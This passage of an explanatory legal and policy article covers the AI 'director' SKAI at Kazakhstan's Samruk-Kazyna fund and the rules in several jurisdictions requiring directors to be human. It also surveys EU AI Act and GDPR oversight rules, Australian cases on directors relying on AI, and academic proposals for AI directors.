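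The board decides by simple majority, which limits what one vote can do. When SKAI joined, the board had six human members, so SKAI could have broken a three-to-three tie. A seventh person joined in December 2025. If all seven people vote yes or no, SKAI can at most turn a four-to-three result into a tie.

Media coverage made SKAI sound more powerful. Marabai reported that SKAI would vote on strategic, financial and governance decisions, and its headline, *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine*, suggested that SKAI would run the fund. IT specialists consulted by Fergana called the appointment "a publicity stunt", though one thought a system trained on well-organised data could be useful.

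The name SKAI also causes confusion, because Samruk-Kazyna now uses it for AI assistants in areas such as procurement and human resources. The fund plans to involve AI in 70% of management decisions within two years, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes*. That target concerns management, so it is not evidence about SKAI's work on the board.

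### Whether SKAI's vote is valid

Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only a natural person (a human being) to be a director. In *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, the lawyer Ospanov (2025) examined whether the separate law on the fund creates an exception. In reply to an association of minority shareholders, the fund cited a clause under which its sole shareholder elects the board. Ospanov argues that this clause settles who chooses the directors, but not who is eligible. According to Birchall, Kazakhstan's financial regulator also considers the AI system's appointment illegal.

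Directors may not delegate their work, but people have to upload SKAI's documents and configure its participation. If someone signs an absentee ballot for SKAI, a court might treat that as delegation. It is also unclear whether SKAI counts towards the quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for a vote to be valid.

A legal challenge to a board decision is most likely to come from a director. Under the law that Ospanov describes, a director who missed a meeting or voted against a decision can challenge it in court if it broke the rules. A shareholder whose interests the decision harmed can also do so, but the fund's only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI. Investors who do business with the fund therefore have little control over whether anyone challenges a decision. Ospanov advises them to ask for written promises that they will be compensated if a court cancels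 a decision because of SKAI's participation.

Official documents describe SKAI's status inconsistently. The stock exchange notice that Ospanov cites called it an independent director. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of its 2025 sustainability report, counts SKAI among the board's eight members but lists only four people as independent directors. *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025), from the Kazakhstan stock exchange (KASE), also gives a total of eight, which means it includes SKAI. A 2026 draft listing document for the fund's railway company, in a section headed *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, describes SKAI as an additional member "on a pilot basis".

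SKAI's independence would be hard to establish in any case. The fund supplies SKAI's data, and SKAI runs on a computer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. A board is supposed to supervise management, and if managers can influence how SKAI votes, they gain a say in their own supervision.

SKAI was still on the board in November 2026, according to Birchall. Kemelova (2026) reported in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* that the fund got a new head on 1 December, while the country's president called for major reform. The pilot has therefore lasted more than a year, but it has not established that an AI can cast a legally valid vote.

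### Who can be a director

Several other countries also require directors to be human, at least in part:

| Jurisdiction | Law | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Joint Stock Companies Law, Article 54(1) | Every director must be a natural person |
| Delaware | General Corporation Law, section 141(b) | Every director must be a natural person |
| Germany | Stock Corporation Act, sections 76(3) and 100(1) | Members of the management and supervisory boards must be natural persons with full legal capacity |
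| Australia | Corporations Act 2001, section 201B | Every director must be an individual aged at least 18 |
| United Kingdom | Companies Act 2006, section 155 | At least one director must be a natural person |

The British rule lets one company be a director of another, but an AI isn't eligible, because software is neither a human being nor a company. A human director also can't simply promise to vote as an AI recommends, because section 173 of the British act requires directors to exercise independent judgement.

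A board can still use a round table before it makes a formal decision. The directors and the AI could vote informally, then the directors could discuss the result and hold a binding vote without the AI. The AI's opinion would influence the decision, but legally, only the directors would have made it.

### Human oversight in European law

The EU's AI Act puts special requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. A board seat alone does not make a system high-risk.

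Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

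These articles don't require a person to decide every case, so they don't rule out a round table. But if an AI's vote outweighs all the doctors' votes combined, the doctors can't reverse its answer by voting. A hospital would need to give someone a separate power to overrule the AI.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match unless at least two people have separately confirmed it. This is a form of double approval, so it reduces false matches but also rejects more correct ones.

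As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Organisations can find the date that applies to their system in the latest consolidated text.

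The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Organisations that rely on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

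A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a human signs it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it to decide whether to offer a contract. If people in an assistant structure almost always follow the AI, its recommendation could therefore be an automated decision in law. The same argument might apply to a round table in which human votes can never change the result.

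### Directors who rely on AI

Australian courts have begun to consider how directors use AI as an assistant. Neely (2026), in *AI in the boardroom*, discusses three decisions:

- In *ASIC v Bekier*, a case about the board of the casino company Star Entertainment, the Federal Court accepted that directors use AI to get through their papers. It objected to private reliance on AI summaries without an agreed policy, and added that technology can't replace judgement.
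- In *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*, two directors had asked ChatGPT how to remove a third, instead of consulting a lawyer. The AI cited a clause that didn't exist in the company's constitution. The judge found that the two had treated the third oppressively, and remarked that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser".
- *Rogers v McDonald's Australia* set four requirements for AI tools: people must be able to trace and test their output, the tools must protect confidential information, and people must supervise them.

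None of this makes it illegal for a director to read an AI summary. Neely concedes that the evidence is limited, but concludes that directors' main risk comes from their records. If the minutes show what the board asked the AI, what the board checked and where it disagreed with the AI, outsiders can distinguish the directors' reasoning from the AI's. Recording each director's view before the AI answers would make this easier, just as recording a doctor's answer before any advice lets a hospital measure the effect of that advice.

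### Proposals for AI directors

In *Corporate Management in the Age of AI* (2019), the legal scholar Martin Petrin distinguishes three roles for AI: assisting managers with tasks, advising them on decisions and making decisions itself. He expects AI to move gradually towards making decisions, and eventually to replace human directors and managers. Existing company law allows AI to assist and advise, but rules that require directors to be human prevent it from replacing them.

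Zhaoyi Li's *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024) proposes a more limited change, under which AI systems could be independent directors but would always be a minority on the board. A fiduciary is someone who must act in another's interest, as directors must for their company. Li hopes AI directors would reduce three problems: managers who put their own interests first, independent directors who aren't really independent, and uneven quality among boards. Heminway reviews the proposal in *Bots as Corporate Directors* (2026).

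The law would have to stop requiring every director to be human, but set a minimum number of human directors for each board. It would also have to regulate AI directors' voting rights, terms of office and contract renewals, and let shareholders take legal action against them.

Li discusses several objections:

- **Bias and conflicts of interest.** The people who select the data or write the code could favour one side. Li calls for varied data, impartial developers, and checks on how companies choose and evaluate an AI director.
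- **False objectivity.** Human directors might trust the AI too much because it seems neutral. Keeping AI directors in the minority limits their formal power, but it doesn't stop people from copying them.
- **Lack of understanding.** Directors may not know why the AI recommends something. Li points to technologies and procedures that could reduce this problem.
- **Loss of human judgement.** Boards sometimes need emotion, moral judgement and a long-term vision. A required number of human directors would keep these on the board, though the AI could still cast the deciding vote.

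Li also considers the cost of such systems and the risk that courts would defer too readily to their decisions. Heminway is still not convinced that boards should hire AI directors, because many questions remain open. But she asks how different Li's proposal is from the present, when directors already rely on public AI tools that weren't designed for the purpose.

A right to sue the AI would not be enough, because damages compensate victims only if someone can pay them and encourage care only if someone fears having to pay. Li builds on a proposal by Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson for companies that provide board services. If such a company supplied the AI director and carried insurance, shareholders could sue the company. The company would then have a reason to test the AI, and it could also insist on controlling how the AI voted.

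Delaware is considering a more radical plan for a new kind of company that an AI agent would run under official supervision (Stan, 2026, *Delaware AIC*). The company could sign contracts, own property and be sued, but victims might recover little if it owned little. In October 2026 the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan (TechSpot, 2026, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*). Delaware was still considering the law in November (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*).

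### Whether human approval improves decisions

Like any human check on an AI, required approval improves accuracy only if the person corrects more mistakes than she introduces. If a doctor approves all of the 85%-accurate AI's answers without changing any, accuracy stays the same, but patients and managers can now blame her for all 120 mistakes.

Human approval can be useful even when it barely changes average accuracy, for example if a person stops a rare but catastrophic mistake or reconsiders a decision on appeal. The person needs time, information and real authority to do this. A doctor can't do it reliably if she has ten seconds per scan, or if she must justify her decision to her manager only when she disagrees with the AI.

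Expecting to be held responsible could make a doctor check more carefully, but it could also make her follow the AI whenever disagreeing looks risky. The experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues don't test how expecting blame changes behaviour, because they measured blame after a mistake.

A hospital can test whether approval works by slipping cases with known answers into the normal workload, including some that the AI gets wrong. If the doctors catch few of the AI's errors, or reject its correct answers as often as its wrong ones, the approval step is mostly a formality. The hospital should then give the doctors more time, have them judge before seeing the AI's answer, or replace routine approval with a procedure that corrects more mistakes.

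Responsibility should also match what each party controls. A doctor can fairly be held responsible for ignoring a warning she had time to read. The hospital should be responsible for her workload and for choosing the AI, and the supplier for defects it hid or failed to test for. If the doctor is held responsible for all of these, the hospital and the supplier have less reason to fix the problems that only they can fix.
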